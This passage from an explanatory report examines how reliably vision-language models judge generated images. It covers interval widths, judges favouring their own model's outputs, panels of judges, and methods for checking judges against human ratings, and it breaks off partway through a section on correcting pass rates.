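Kumar and colleagues' main version predicts the human score from the judge's score-token probabilities and lets the width vary from one answer to the next. On a scale that spans 4 points, the average width was 2.85 for Gemini, 3.05 for LLaVA-Critic and 3.13 for Phi-4. LLaVA-Critic's results for five of the 14 kinds of task were:

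| Dataset | Subject | Correlation | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| AesBench | Aesthetics | 0.402 | 2.08 |
| WIT | General knowledge | 0.164 | 2.38 |
| ChartQA | Charts | 0.507 | 3.08 |
| DiffusionDB | AI-generated pictures | 0.089 | 3.41 |
| InfographicsVQA | Infographics | 0.411 | 3.50 |

Of the 14 datasets, DiffusionDB is the closest to this subject, though even there the judge rated text about the pictures. LLaVA-Critic did badly on it, with almost no correlation and the second-widest intervals.

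A developer learns very little from an interval about 3 points wide. Across the whole benchmark, 89 percent of the human scores were between 2 and 5, so a developer could predict "2 to 5" for every answer without a judge and be right almost as often. Gemini's intervals were only slightly better than this fixed prediction. When Kumar and colleagues rounded the ends of LLaVA-Critic's intervals to whole scores, 69 percent of the intervals covered every possible score, from 1 to 5.

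### The gap between ranking and scoring

To compare the two abilities, Kumar and colleagues define a ranking-scoring gap:

RSG = |correlation| − (1 − width / (*K* − 1)),

where *K* is the number of points on the scale. The part in brackets is 1 when the interval has no width and 0 when it covers the whole scale. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap is 0.459 − (1 − 2.85/4), or about 0.17. A positive gap is meant to show that a judge ranks better than it scores. LLaVA-Critic's gap is 0.28 for charts and −0.24 for WIT.

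The gap doesn't measure how good a judge is. A gap of 0 can come from a perfect judge, with a correlation of 1 and a width of 0, or a useless one, with a correlation of 0 and a width of 4. Phi-4 has the smallest overall gap of the three judges, at 0.09, mainly because it is the worst at ranking.

A wide interval means that human scores vary a lot even among answers that the judge responds to in the same way. It doesn't show that the judge uses the scale wrongly, because the fitted rule corrects any constant shift before anyone measures the width. The harsh judge of the birthday cards, for example, would get an interval of zero width, since adding 2 to its score always gives the human score.

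A wider range of quality can increase both the correlation and the width. In the earlier model, where human and judge scores each equal the true quality plus an error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the width of a 90 percent interval (for normal distributions and a scale without ends) is

width = 3.29 × √((2*V* + 1) / (*V* + 1)),

where *V* is the variance of true quality. Raising *V* from 0.25 to 4, which raises the correlation from 0.2 to 0.8, also widens the interval from 3.6 to 4.4 points. LLaVA-Critic's high correlation and wide intervals on charts may therefore mean only that those answers varied more in quality than the answers in WIT.

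### Noisy human scores

Errors in the human scores can make a judge seem to compress the scale, an effect called *regression to the mean*. If a rater gives a 1 to an answer that deserves a 2, a judge that correctly gives it a 2 looks too lenient. Many of the answers people rated 1 deserve a higher score and many they rated 5 deserve a lower one, so even an accurate judge would tend to give these answers less extreme scores than people did.

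Errors in the human ratings could have a large effect here. The human scores average 3.4, and if rating errors cause half of their variance, the answers rated 1 would deserve about 2.2 on average and those rated 5 about 4.2. Even a judge that gave every answer the score it deserved would then appear to rate the worst answers 1.2 points too high and the best ones 0.8 points too low. Errors of this size could explain all of Gemini's leniency towards the worst answers and most of the three judges' harshness towards the best ones. They wouldn't fully explain the leniency of LLaVA-Critic (1.7 points) or Phi-4 (2.0 points). Nobody knows how large the rating errors are, because only one person scored each answer.

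With two raters, researchers can test whether compression is real. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested 11 language models that graded four sets of student essays. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first rater's score, then compared the judges with the second rater, whose errors had no effect on the grouping. All 11 judges still compressed the scale on two sets. They showed no compression on the third and tended to exaggerate differences in quality on the fourth. Compression is therefore real in some tasks, but developers can't assume it occurs in theirs.

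Noisy scores usually widen conformal intervals as well. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, calibrated an image classifier on labels from one person per image, aiming for 90 percent coverage. The resulting sets of possible labels were larger than necessary, and 93 percent of them contained the majority choice of about 50 people. The same happened with ratings of photographs' attractiveness when the calibration scores came from 10 people instead of about 200. In simulations, though, two kinds of error made intervals miss the true value too often. Errors in one direction shifted the intervals, and errors that pulled scores towards the average made them too narrow. Raters who avoid 1s and 5s could make intervals too narrow in the same way.

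Kumar and colleagues' comparison fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. On Polaris, a set of 8,726 image captions with scores averaged over several people, LLaVA-Critic's intervals were 0.68 points wide, 4.5 times narrower than on the first benchmark. Its scores had a correlation of 0.906 with people's, and it gave a 1 to 99.6 percent of the captions that people rated 1. But Polaris differs in its task as well as its labels, and captions may be easier to judge. Having several people rescore the original answers would distinguish between the two explanations.

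The choice of judge matters too. On 924 Polaris captions, Phi-4's intervals were 3.60 points wide and its scores had a correlation of 0.128 with human ratings. This counts against Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that reliability depends mainly on the task and the labels.

### What the 90 percent guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the average over all items, not to each image or each level of quality. LLaVA-Critic's intervals contained the human score 90.0 percent of the time overall, but coverage varied widely:

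| Human score | Intervals that contained it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53.0% |
| 2 | 86.9% |
| 3 | 99.7% |
| 4 | 98.2% |
| 5 | 92.4% |

Coverage was worst for the answers that are most important for a safety check to catch. Rounding the ends of the intervals raised their coverage to 88.9 percent but made most intervals useless.

Calibrating separately for different kinds of task can help. When Kumar and colleagues did this for easy, medium and hard tasks, the rounded intervals for easy tasks shrank from 3.55 to 2.96 points, and coverage on hard tasks rose from 96.7 to 98.2 percent. A developer could calibrate separately for requests for a new picture and requests to go back to an earlier one. They couldn't do the same for good and bad images, because nobody knows the human score of a new image in advance.

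The guarantee also assumes that the new images and the calibration images are *exchangeable*, as if drawn at random from the same pool. Calibration on birthday cards gives no guarantee for comic strips. The assumption can also fail when conversations get longer, or when the developer changes the image generator or the judge. In Sunkavalli's study, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score of the same essays by 133 points out of 1,000.

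Even when the assumption holds, the interval only predicts the rating a human would give. If the raters in the calibration set tended to miss puppies under tables, the intervals would reflect the same mistake.

### The same answers with very different pass rates

The clearest evidence of how bad scaling affects a pass mark comes from judges of text. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared 33 judge set-ups, built from six families of language models, with 4,501 workers' ratings of AI responses to workplace tasks. Each response had one rating, from a worker who reported experience in the relevant occupation. On the nine-point scale, 7 or more meant the response was usable without edits.

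Workers accepted 61.1 percent of the responses. The judges' acceptance rates ran from 3.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. Errors in the workers' ratings can't explain that range, because all the judges scored essentially the same responses.

Rank agreement was a poor guide to how far a judge's scores were from workers' scores. Claude Opus 4.7 and a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained on workers' ratings put pairs of responses in the workers' order about equally often, with accuracies of 0.595 and 0.596, where 0.5 is chance. But Opus scored responses 3.2 points lower than workers on average, and the Qwen judge scored them 1.2 points higher. The judges also often got the order wrong. The best judge with nearly complete results had an accuracy of 0.658, while a simple statistical model based on the words in each response reached 0.643.

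A correct average doesn't guarantee a correct pass rate either. GPT-OSS-120B's average was only 0.12 points too high, but its scores were bunched near the pass mark, and it accepted 78.4 percent of responses. When Lyu and Thompson chose a judge by its ranking accuracy on half the tasks, its acceptance rate on the other half was wrong by 10.5 percentage points on average. Choosing by acceptance rate reduced that error to 5.8 points and lowered ranking accuracy by only 0.018.

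Better ranking can come with worse scoring. Lyu and Thompson gave the trained Qwen judge all the responses to a task at once, along with some scored examples. The judge's correlation with individual ratings rose from 0.214 to 0.263, but its correlation with workers' average rating for each task fell from 0.215 to 0.096. It may have been scoring the responses relative to one another. If a judge scored birthday cards this way, it could give the best of four cards a high score even if all four contained an unwanted puppy. The evidence for this trade-off is limited, since four untrained models showed no clear fall in agreement with the task averages.

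### Pass rates and averages for generated images

Some judges rank image systems as people do and also give similar scores. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) tested systems that translate the text inside images, with a rubric specific to each image. Two judges ranked four systems in the same order as people, and Lin's coefficient was about 0.99 for both, although the judges' average score for every system was slightly too high. These figures come from only four system averages, so they don't show how accurate the judges were on single images.

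In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a VLM's overall ratings of generated images had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the average of two people's ratings, compared with 0.68 for another person's ratings. The VLM's average rating was only 0.02 points too low. But it was too lenient about visible flaws such as unreadable text, and a developer who checked only the overall ratings would miss this leniency.

A judge's error rate can also differ between the systems it compares, in which case the errors don't cancel out. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compared two ways of getting better images from a generator. One trained the generator further with reinforcement learning, and the other generated 16 images and had a VLM pick the best. In two checks against human labels, a judge from a different model family passed 32.2 and 35.7 percent of the picked images that people called wrong, but only 17.7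 and 10.1 percent of the wrong images from the trained generator. All three VLM judges showed this pattern and reported a smaller gap between the methods than people did. One likely reason is that a VLM picker tends to choose wrong images that look right to other VLMs.

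## Whether judges favour their own model's output

Developers often compare several companies' assistants using a judge from one of those companies. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants, so measuring it requires an estimate of quality that doesn't come from the judge.

In this invented example, assistants A, B and C each draw many birthday cards. The models behind them then act as judges, along with model D, an updated version of C that drew nothing. The average scores out of 10 are:

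| Cards by | People | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Judge A gives its own cards an 8, the highest score in the table, but it doesn't favour them. People also like A's cards best, and judge A scores every assistant's cards one point higher than people do. Judge C gives its own cards only a 6, yet it does favour them, because it scores them one point above people's rating and everyone else's one point below. The measure is

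self-preference = (judge − people, on its own outputs) − (judge − people, on other models' outputs).

This gives 1 − 1 = 0 for judge A and 1 − (−1) = 2 for judge C.

Judge D also adds 2 points to C's cards, although it didn't draw them. This is *family preference*, a bias towards the outputs of a related model. C and D may both score a certain style of picture higher, in which case C would favour a related model's cards as much as its own. Replacing judge C with judge D would then leave the bias in place.

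Many studies report only that judges score their own output higher. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee and colleagues) reports this for written answers about images, without separating favour from quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that such results can mislead. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own text answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3 percent of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's answers 50.0 percent of the time. A panel of three other models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5 percent of the time, so by that standard Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, even though it preferred them more often than Llama did.

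### Twelve models scoring one another's captions

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, tested VLMs as judges of captions, not generated images. Twelve VLMs (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ten open models) each wrote a one-sentence caption for 4,500 photographs, 54,000 in all. Every model then scored every caption from 0 to 100, once with human-written reference captions and once without, which produced 1,296,000 scores.

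Averaging over the photographs gives a table of twelve judges by twelve caption writers. The researchers standardised it in two steps:

1. For each judge, they subtracted its average score and divided by the standard deviation of its scores for the twelve writers. This removes the judge's leniency and its habit of using a wide or narrow range.
2. For each writer, they did the same across the twelve judges. This removes the quality of the captions, as the judges collectively see it.

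The remaining numbers show which judges rate a model's captions unusually highly. All twelve models had a positive number when judging their own captions, with and without the reference captions. If positive and negative values were equally likely and independent, all twelve would be positive about once in 4,096 tries, so chance is a poor explanation. Without references, the values ranged from 0.86 for Molmo-7B-D to 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B, with GPT-4o at 1.08 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.84.

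These values don't measure how many points a judge added to its own captions. With twelve judges, the highest possible value is √11, or about 3.3, which a judge reaches when the other eleven agree exactly and its own score is higher by any amount. A single outlier can also hide self-preference. With references, Qwen2.5-VL had a value of only 0.49, but LLaVA-1.5 had given Qwen2.5-VL's captions extremely low scores. Leaving out LLaVA-1.5 raised the value to 0.93.

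Some judges also seemed to favour related models. Four of the models build on Qwen language models, and when these judged one another, 9 of the 12 values were positive, the second-highest count among the 495 possible groups of four. LLaVA-1.5 favoured its two successors, which reuse parts of its training data or design. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, also strongly favoured each other, so a judge's maker does not reliably predict which models it will favour.

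Nobody collected human ratings of these 54,000 captions, so "quality" here means the average score from the twelve judges. If one model correctly identifies an object that the others miss, the high score it gives its own caption will look like self-preference even if the caption deserves it. The second step also removes any preference that all twelve judges share.

The paper's examples suggest that a judge may instead be misreading the photograph the same way twice, once when writing the caption and again when scoring it. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a caption that mistook some wood for beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most judges scored it below their own averages, but Gemini gave it full marks. DeepSeek-VL2 likewise gave a high score to its own caption that called a bow a blowgun. If so, removing a stylistic bias wouldn't correct these scores.

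### How much of the favour is leniency

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EduIllustrate*, had language models explain school maths and science problems in text and diagrams, which the models drew by writing program code. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview judged the results on eight criteria, half of them about the diagrams. As a check, the researchers had GPT-5 judge the explanations for 20 of the problems as well:

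| Explanations by | GPT-5's score (%) | Gemini's score (%) | GPT-5 minus Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8 | 61.2 | +20.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | 79.6 | 88.8 | −9.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 78.8 | 81.2 | −2.4 |
| Qwen 3.5-35B | 74.6 | 67.8 | +7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.8 | 63.4 | +9.4 |

Each judge ranked its own explanations first, so a developer choosing between these five models would get a different winner from each judge. Gemini ranked GPT-5's explanations last.

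Bi and colleagues conclude that Gemini's self-preference, at 9.2 points, is less than half of GPT-5's 20.6. But GPT-5 was also the more lenient judge, scoring the three models unrelated to either judge 4.7 points higher on average. This raises its measured self-preference and lowers Gemini's. After correcting for this difference, the two are nearly equal, at 15.9 points for GPT-5 and 13.9 for Gemini.

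A constant correction for leniency may be too simple, since GPT-5 was most lenient towards the explanations that Gemini scored lowest. Gemini gave GPT-5's explanations 61.2 percent. A straight line fitted to the three unrelated models predicts that GPT-5 would give explanations with that score 72.2 percent, but it gave its own 81.8 percent, 9.6 points more. The same line predicts 81.4 percent for Gemini's explanations, close to the 79.6 percent that GPT-5 gave them. Leniency therefore accounts for roughly a quarter to a half of the 20.6-point gap between the two judges' scores for GPT-5's explanations, depending on the correction. Both estimates are uncertain because they rest on only three models and 20 problems.

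The rest of the gap could come from GPT-5 overrating its own work, Gemini underrating it, or both. Twenty experts scored 30 explanations elsewhere in the study, but Bi and colleagues used those scores to check Gemini's scoring in general, not to determine which judge was right about GPT-5. Gemini's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.83 on whether diagrams matched the problem, but at only 0.39 on layout.

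### Mixed results from text

In tests, language models judging text have not consistently favoured their own output. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 other models to 100 requests. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points out of 10. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, in both orders.

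The measure is how often a model picked its own answer in both orders, minus how often it picked a given answer in both orders when other models had written the pair. The difference was 74.1 − 43.4 = 30.7 percentage points for LongCat-Flash-Chat and 19.3 − 42.2 = −22.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three were near zero.

A result near zero doesn't always mean a judge is fair. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the three, had a rate of 0.7 percent in both situations, so it must have chosen almost entirely by position. Which pairs count as equal in quality also depends on the judgments of two models. On a set of deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the automatic method about 80 percent of the time on whether two answers were equally good.

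Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which five models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five models then chose between each description and one by a person. Żatuchin modelled the share of choices in favour of the model's text as

share = overall average + writer effect + judge effect + own-model premium,

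where the premium applies only when a model judges its own text. In the invented table, judges A, B and C give their own cards 6.67 on average and one another's cards 6, so the premium is 0.67. It averages judge C's 2 points with two zeros.

The premium in the real data was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The experiment had a 97 percent chance of detecting a premium of 5 points, so a large average effect is unlikely for these models, all from 2024 or earlier. The models did all prefer GPT-4's product descriptions to human ones, choosing them 77 to 95 percent of the time, while people chose them 36 percent of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and acknowledges that the question is relevant to its business, but the data are public and come from other researchers.

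An average premium near zero for a model's own output is compatible with Yang and colleagues' results, because the bias of models that favour their own output can offset the bias of those that disfavour it.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, found more favour, mostly between related models. They collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and examined 12 combinations of a judge and a related model that wrote answers. For each, they measured how much more the judge preferred that model's answers than people did, then subtracted the same figure for six unrelated judges. Nine of the 12 results were positive, between 5.2 and 11.0 percentage points, and the largest was GPT-5's favour towards the much older GPT-4.

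A model judged its own answers in only two of the 12 combinations. GPT-4o mini favoured its own by 10.0 points, while Llama-3.3-70B disfavoured its own by 3.2. GPT-4o mini also disfavoured GPT-4's answers by 7.0 points, so a judge doesn't necessarily favour a related model's answers.

The human ratings cancel out of this measure if everyone has rated the same pairs, because subtracting "unrelated judges minus people" from "judge minus people" leaves "judge minus unrelated judges". The results therefore mainly show that related judges differ from unrelated ones, and they can't show which are closer to people. The effect was larger for overall quality (5.7 points) and naturalness (5.3) than for safety (1.7). If that pattern extends to images, a question such as "Does this card suit the conversation?" would leave more room for favouritism than "Is there a dog?"

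### Whether the cause carries over to pictures

The usual explanation for self-preference in text is that judges give higher scores to text they assign a high probability. A language model tends to write such text, and it assigns the text a high probability again when judging it. Wataoka and colleagues, whose work Żatuchin summarises, found that judges give higher scores to predictable text whoever wrote it. A judge could therefore favour its own text without recognising it, and related models could favour one another's text because they assign similar probabilities. Koyama and colleagues suggest that this also happens with captions.

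It is less clear how this bias would work for pictures. Many assistants write a prompt and send it to a separate image model. A VLM judge takes the resulting picture as input and assigns probabilities only to the words of its own reply, so it has no probability for the picture that could raise the score. Text could still introduce the bias. If the judge sees the assistant's message next to the card, it may give a higher score because the wording is familiar.

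A model that serves as both assistant and judge could also misread the conversation the same way in both roles. For example, the assistant might interpret "go back to the first version but keep the lanterns" as the first version with lanterns, and produce the dusk card. As judge, the same model may interpret the request that way too and pass the card. This would be like Gemini's mistake with the beehives, and it could happen whichever image model drew the card.

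Some models both generate and judge images. In *SRUM* (2025), a model scores its own images, and the scores guide its further training. Models tested on IMUG-Bench can also select among their own images. If a model produces pictures as a series of tokens, as it does text, it can assign a probability to a picture, and the explanation from text might apply directly. But if a model uses different components to draw pictures and to read them, a picture that was probable when the model drew it needn't get a higher score. Either design risks shared mistakes, since a model that draws a willow when asked for an apple tree may also identify the willow as an apple tree.

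*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) offers indirect evidence that VLMs don't read their own family's pictures any better. VLMs counted features in altered pictures of animals and logos, and tended to give the number found in the normal version. GPT-4.1 made this mistake on about 89 percent of questions about logos made by GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made it on all the questions about animal pictures made by Gemini 2.0 Flash. These questions tested counting, so a judge could still favour its own family's pictures even if it reads them badly.

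### Tests on generated images

The few tests on generated images have found that judges show little favour towards their own company's images. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026), image models added fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 photographs taken from cars. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each result looked real and kept the rest of the scene intact. None favoured its own company's images, and Gemini was harsher on Google's. Without human ratings, we can't tell whether Gemini was too harsh or the others too lenient.

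Three benchmarks compared rankings by judges from different companies:

- In *IGenBench* (2026), judges from Google, Zhipu AI and OpenAI ranked ten generators of infographics in nearly the same order, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.95. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 came third according to the Google judge and fourth according to the OpenAI judge.
- Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MDMR-Bench*, tested images that combine elements from several reference pictures. Gemini 3 Pro scored OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 at 88.8 percent, above Google's own Nano Banana Pro at 85.1. GPT-5.4 had the same top three. Gemini had also written the checklists, though, so a bias in the questions would affect both judges.
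- In *VIF-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the same ranking of image generators.

Matching rankings rule out only a favour large enough to change the order. The scores in *VIF-Bench* show how a smaller one could go unnoticed:

| Generator | GPT-5's score | Gemini 2.5 Flash's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 7.55 | 7.65 | −0.10 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 7.49 | 7.60 | −0.11 |
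| Qwen-Image-2511 | 4.84 | 5.04 | −0.20 |
| Qwen-Image-2509 | 3.77 | 4.09 | −0.32 |

GPT-5 seems slightly harsh on OpenAI's images but was harsher on Qwen's, which gave OpenAI's a relative advantage of about 0.15 points. This is much smaller than the gap of almost 3 points between the companies' generators, and it may only reflect Gemini being more lenient towards poor images. But 0.15 points could decide the winner between two closely matched assistants.

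As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have used human ratings to measure whether judges favour their own model's images when scoring how well images fit a conversation. Evidence from captions and illustrated explanations is a reason to test for this bias, but results on generated images suggest that any bias may be small when a separate model draws the picture.

### Remedies

A judge from another model family avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but it may share the preferences or blind spots of the judge it replaces. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, a judge from a different family made the same kind of error as the original judge when scoring images that a VLM had picked, though the error was smaller and clear in only one of two checks. Using a judge four times as large from the original family didn't remove the problem either.

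**Panels** average the scores of several judges, which reduces the effect of a judge favouring its own model but doesn't remove it. If one of three judges adds 2 points to its own model's images, their average score rises by 0.67. A developer could exclude each judge from scoring its own model's images, but then a different panel would score each assistant, and one assistant might do better only because its panel was more lenient. To avoid this, the developer would first have to put the judges' scores on a common scale.

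Koyama and colleagues built a panel called Pomms by choosing and weighting judges to match human ratings of captions. These were the results without reference captions, with agreement measured by Kendall's tau times 100:

| Judge | Self-preference | Agreement on Nebula | Agreement on Flickr8k-Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.08 | 56.1 | 61.5 |
| Panel of three | 0.45 | 56.6 | 62.7 |
| Panel of five | 0.15 | 56.4 | 59.0 |

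Self-preference fell partly because of how it is measured, which is by how far a judge departs from the average of the judges. An average of several judges will usually be closer to that overall average than a single judge is. Agreement with people is a better test. On that test, the panel of three gained only slightly, and the panel of five did worse than GPT-4o on one of the two benchmarks.

Panels work best when judges make different mistakes. In Mikhailov and colleagues' study of text, when one of the five best judges was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69 percent of the time, although judges were wrong on 38 percent of comparisons overall. In 8.9 percent of comparisons, all five agreed on a verdict that people rejected. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best judge alone.

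**Hiding who made an output** takes little effort and is worth doing. Żatuchin cites research by Chae and colleagues in which merely labelling a text as the judge's own changed its score. For images, the developer should remove company names, watermarks and, where possible, the assistant's accompanying message. But a judge can still respond to a familiar style. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both text answers in the same style, which cut Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. This would work poorly for birthday cards, because repainting them all in one style could destroy the flat colours the man wanted.

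Asking judges about separate qualities may also reduce this bias. Yang and colleagues had biased judges choose the better answer on each of five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and then took a majority vote. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5 percent compared with judges that scored each answer separately. Part of the reduction may therefore come from comparing the answers directly rather than from splitting up the question.

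Of the remedies here, only human ratings can reveal a bias shared by all the judges. *MemeCULT-1K* (2026) used them to check judges of written explanations of memes. Qwen3-32B gave Qwen3-VL-8B's explanations an average of 3.27, compared with 3.38 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.80 from people. Qwen3-32B therefore did not favour the model from its own family. The two judges roughly agreed, and only the human ratings showed that both scored the explanations too low.

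## Why and how to check a judge against human ratings

A developer can't tell from a judge's scores alone how far they are from people's. The argument for collecting human ratings has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether an image fits a conversation depends partly on how people take it.
2. Judges make systematic errors.
3. More scores from the same judge don't remove its systematic errors.
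4. Judges can agree with one another because they make the same errors.
5. To know how well a judge measures fit, a developer therefore needs some human ratings of the same task.

### Testing the argument

Only some requirements depend on how people interpret an image. A developer could test whether a judge detects dogs without human ratings, by painting dogs into some birthday cards. But when a request is ambiguous, as with "keep the lanterns", the judge should be checked against how people interpret the request.

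The evidence for systematic error is strongest for older judges, such as those that gave higher scores to pictures with the instruction written on them. Newer judges may make fewer such errors, but a developer can't tell whether a new judge is free of them without comparing its scores with something else.

Scoring more images narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct a judge's systematic error. If a judge passes 80 percent of ten thousand images, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from 79.2 to 80.8 percent, even if people would pass only 73 percent of them. Comparing two assistants doesn't always cancel the error, because a judge can overrate one assistant's images more than the other's.

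*EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of judges agreeing with each other but not with people. Two VLMs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored the slides, spreadsheets, web pages and other visual files that AI agents produced for office tasks. The two models' scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.866 over 1,428 cases. On the 24 visual items that people also rated, Sonnet's correlation with people was −0.259. With so few items, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.2. We therefore can't conclude that Sonnet tends to rank items in the opposite order to people, but a correlation near 0.866 is very unlikely.

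Judges that agree with one another sometimes agree with people too. In *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), three judges assessed written replies to flawed questions about images. Their agreement with one another, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.70, and their kappa with people was 0.71. But a developer who measures only the agreement among judges can't tell whether the judges also agree with people.

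### Objections to relying on people

Human ratings are noisy, but averaging them reduces the noise if the raters' errors are independent. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.5, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.75 by the Spearman–Brown formula, and the average of five has a reliability of 0.83. Specific questions also make people more consistent. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) asked annotators which of two people, if either, an image showed in a stereotyped role. The annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.98 on 390 images.

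Collecting human ratings also takes less time than it seems, because the developer needs only a sample. If three people each rate the same 200 conversations at a minute apiece, they need ten hours in total, while rating all ten thousand once would take 167 hours.

A more serious objection is that a good judge may detect details that a hurried rater misses. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with people on simple photographs with known labels. The average person labelled 94 percent correctly, and 9 of the 45 combinations of judge and prompt did at least as well. If most raters miss a small puppy under the tea table, averaging their scores won't correct the error, just as averaging a judge's scores doesn't correct an error it makes consistently.

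The developer can have a careful reviewer examine the cases where the judge and the human raters disagree. The reviewer shouldn't know which verdict came from the judge. The reviewer should also examine some cases where the two agree, because both may have overlooked the same detail in the image.

Developers still need human ratings despite these objections, but they should treat a quick rating as evidence about the image rather than the final answer.

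### A result on one task may not hold for another

In the same study, Sonnet agreed with people much more closely on text, where its scores for 24 written items had a correlation of 0.790 with theirs (95 percent interval roughly 0.56 to 0.91). This interval doesn't overlap with the one for visual files, so even these small samples show that a developer couldn't have used the text result to predict how well Sonnet would agree with people on visual files. Sonnet's average score was also close to people's on text (0.504 against 0.476, on a scale from 0 to 1) but too low on visual files (0.492 against 0.666).

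A judge's accuracy on the same task can also change with the image generator. Park and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash answer the same questions about stereotyped roles as their annotators. It matched the human labels for 92.7 percent of images from two open generators, but for only 69.5 percent of images from four proprietary ones. They therefore used human labels for their main results.

The higher figure doesn't mean that Gemini judged the open generators' images better. Those generators often failed to follow the prompt, so 93.6 percent of their images showed neither person in the stereotyped role. A judge that always answered "cannot be determined" would have been right slightly more often than Gemini. On the proprietary generators' images, the same answer would have been right only about 40 percent of the time. A developer who checked Gemini only on the open generators' images would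 therefore have reported a high accuracy that a judge could reach without looking at the images.

A judge's agreement with human ratings can also differ between qualities of the same image. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, had four older VLMs rate photographs of skin lesions. All four did well enough to replace a human rater on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetric. A judge that reliably detects flat, bold colours in a birthday card may likewise be unreliable about whether the tree is the same one as before.

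### Collecting the ratings

The sample should cover the situations where the developer will use the judge. Suppose four assistants each draw cards in short and long conversations, and the judge scores them from 1 to 5. Taking five images for each combination of assistant, early or late turn, and score gives 200 images. A simple random sample might contain very few images from late turns or with low scores, which often matter most. It is also better to take only one image from each conversation, because images from the same conversation may share a mistake.

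Sampling equally across scores makes the range of quality wider than in ordinary use, which tends to raise the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings. The developer should therefore weight each image by how common its score is in ordinary use, or check the correlation on a random sample as well.

Studies sometimes use too few images to measure precisely how well a judge agrees with people. If a judge's Spearman correlation with human ratings is 0.5 on 24 images, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. With 200 randomly chosen images, it runs from about 0.4 to 0.6.

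Raters need to see the whole conversation, including the earlier pictures, just as the judge does. If the judge uses a checklist, raters should first score how well the image fits without seeing the list. They can then answer the same questions as the judge. The first rating can reveal a requirement that the list leaves out, and the answers can reveal where the judge misread the picture.

Raters shouldn't see the judge's score. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) checked GPT-5 mini's scores for written answers to questions about images. They chose 250 answers spread evenly over the range of scores, which is good practice, but they then showed four people the judge's scores and asked how appropriate they were. They report a correlation of 0.820 as evidence that the judge agrees with people.

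Asking raters whether the judge's score seems appropriate is a weaker test than asking them for their own score. Suppose the judge gives the puppy card a 5 and explains that it has the original garden and the lanterns. A rater who reads this may look for those two things, find them, and approve the score. The same rater, given only the conversation and the card, might have noticed the puppy. Many people would also accept either a 3 or a 4 as appropriate, so it is hard to tell from their approval which score they would have given. Asking people to review the judge's explanations is still useful for finding out why it makes mistakes, as long as they give their own ratings first.

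With at least three raters per image, the developer can measure the human ceiling fairly. The simplest way is to compare each rater with the average of the others, and then compare the judge with those same averages. Fu and colleagues' study of single images did not use the same test for the judge and the raters.

The developer may want to use some of the ratings to improve the judge. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, adding four examples with human labels to the prompt helped nearly all the judges. The final check has to exclude those examples and any others used to choose the prompt or the scale, or the result will look too good.

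### Correcting a pass rate

Human ratings can also correct a judge's results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. It needs three numbers:

- *p*, the share of images that the judge passes
- *q*₁, the share of good images that the judge passes, known as its *sensitivity*
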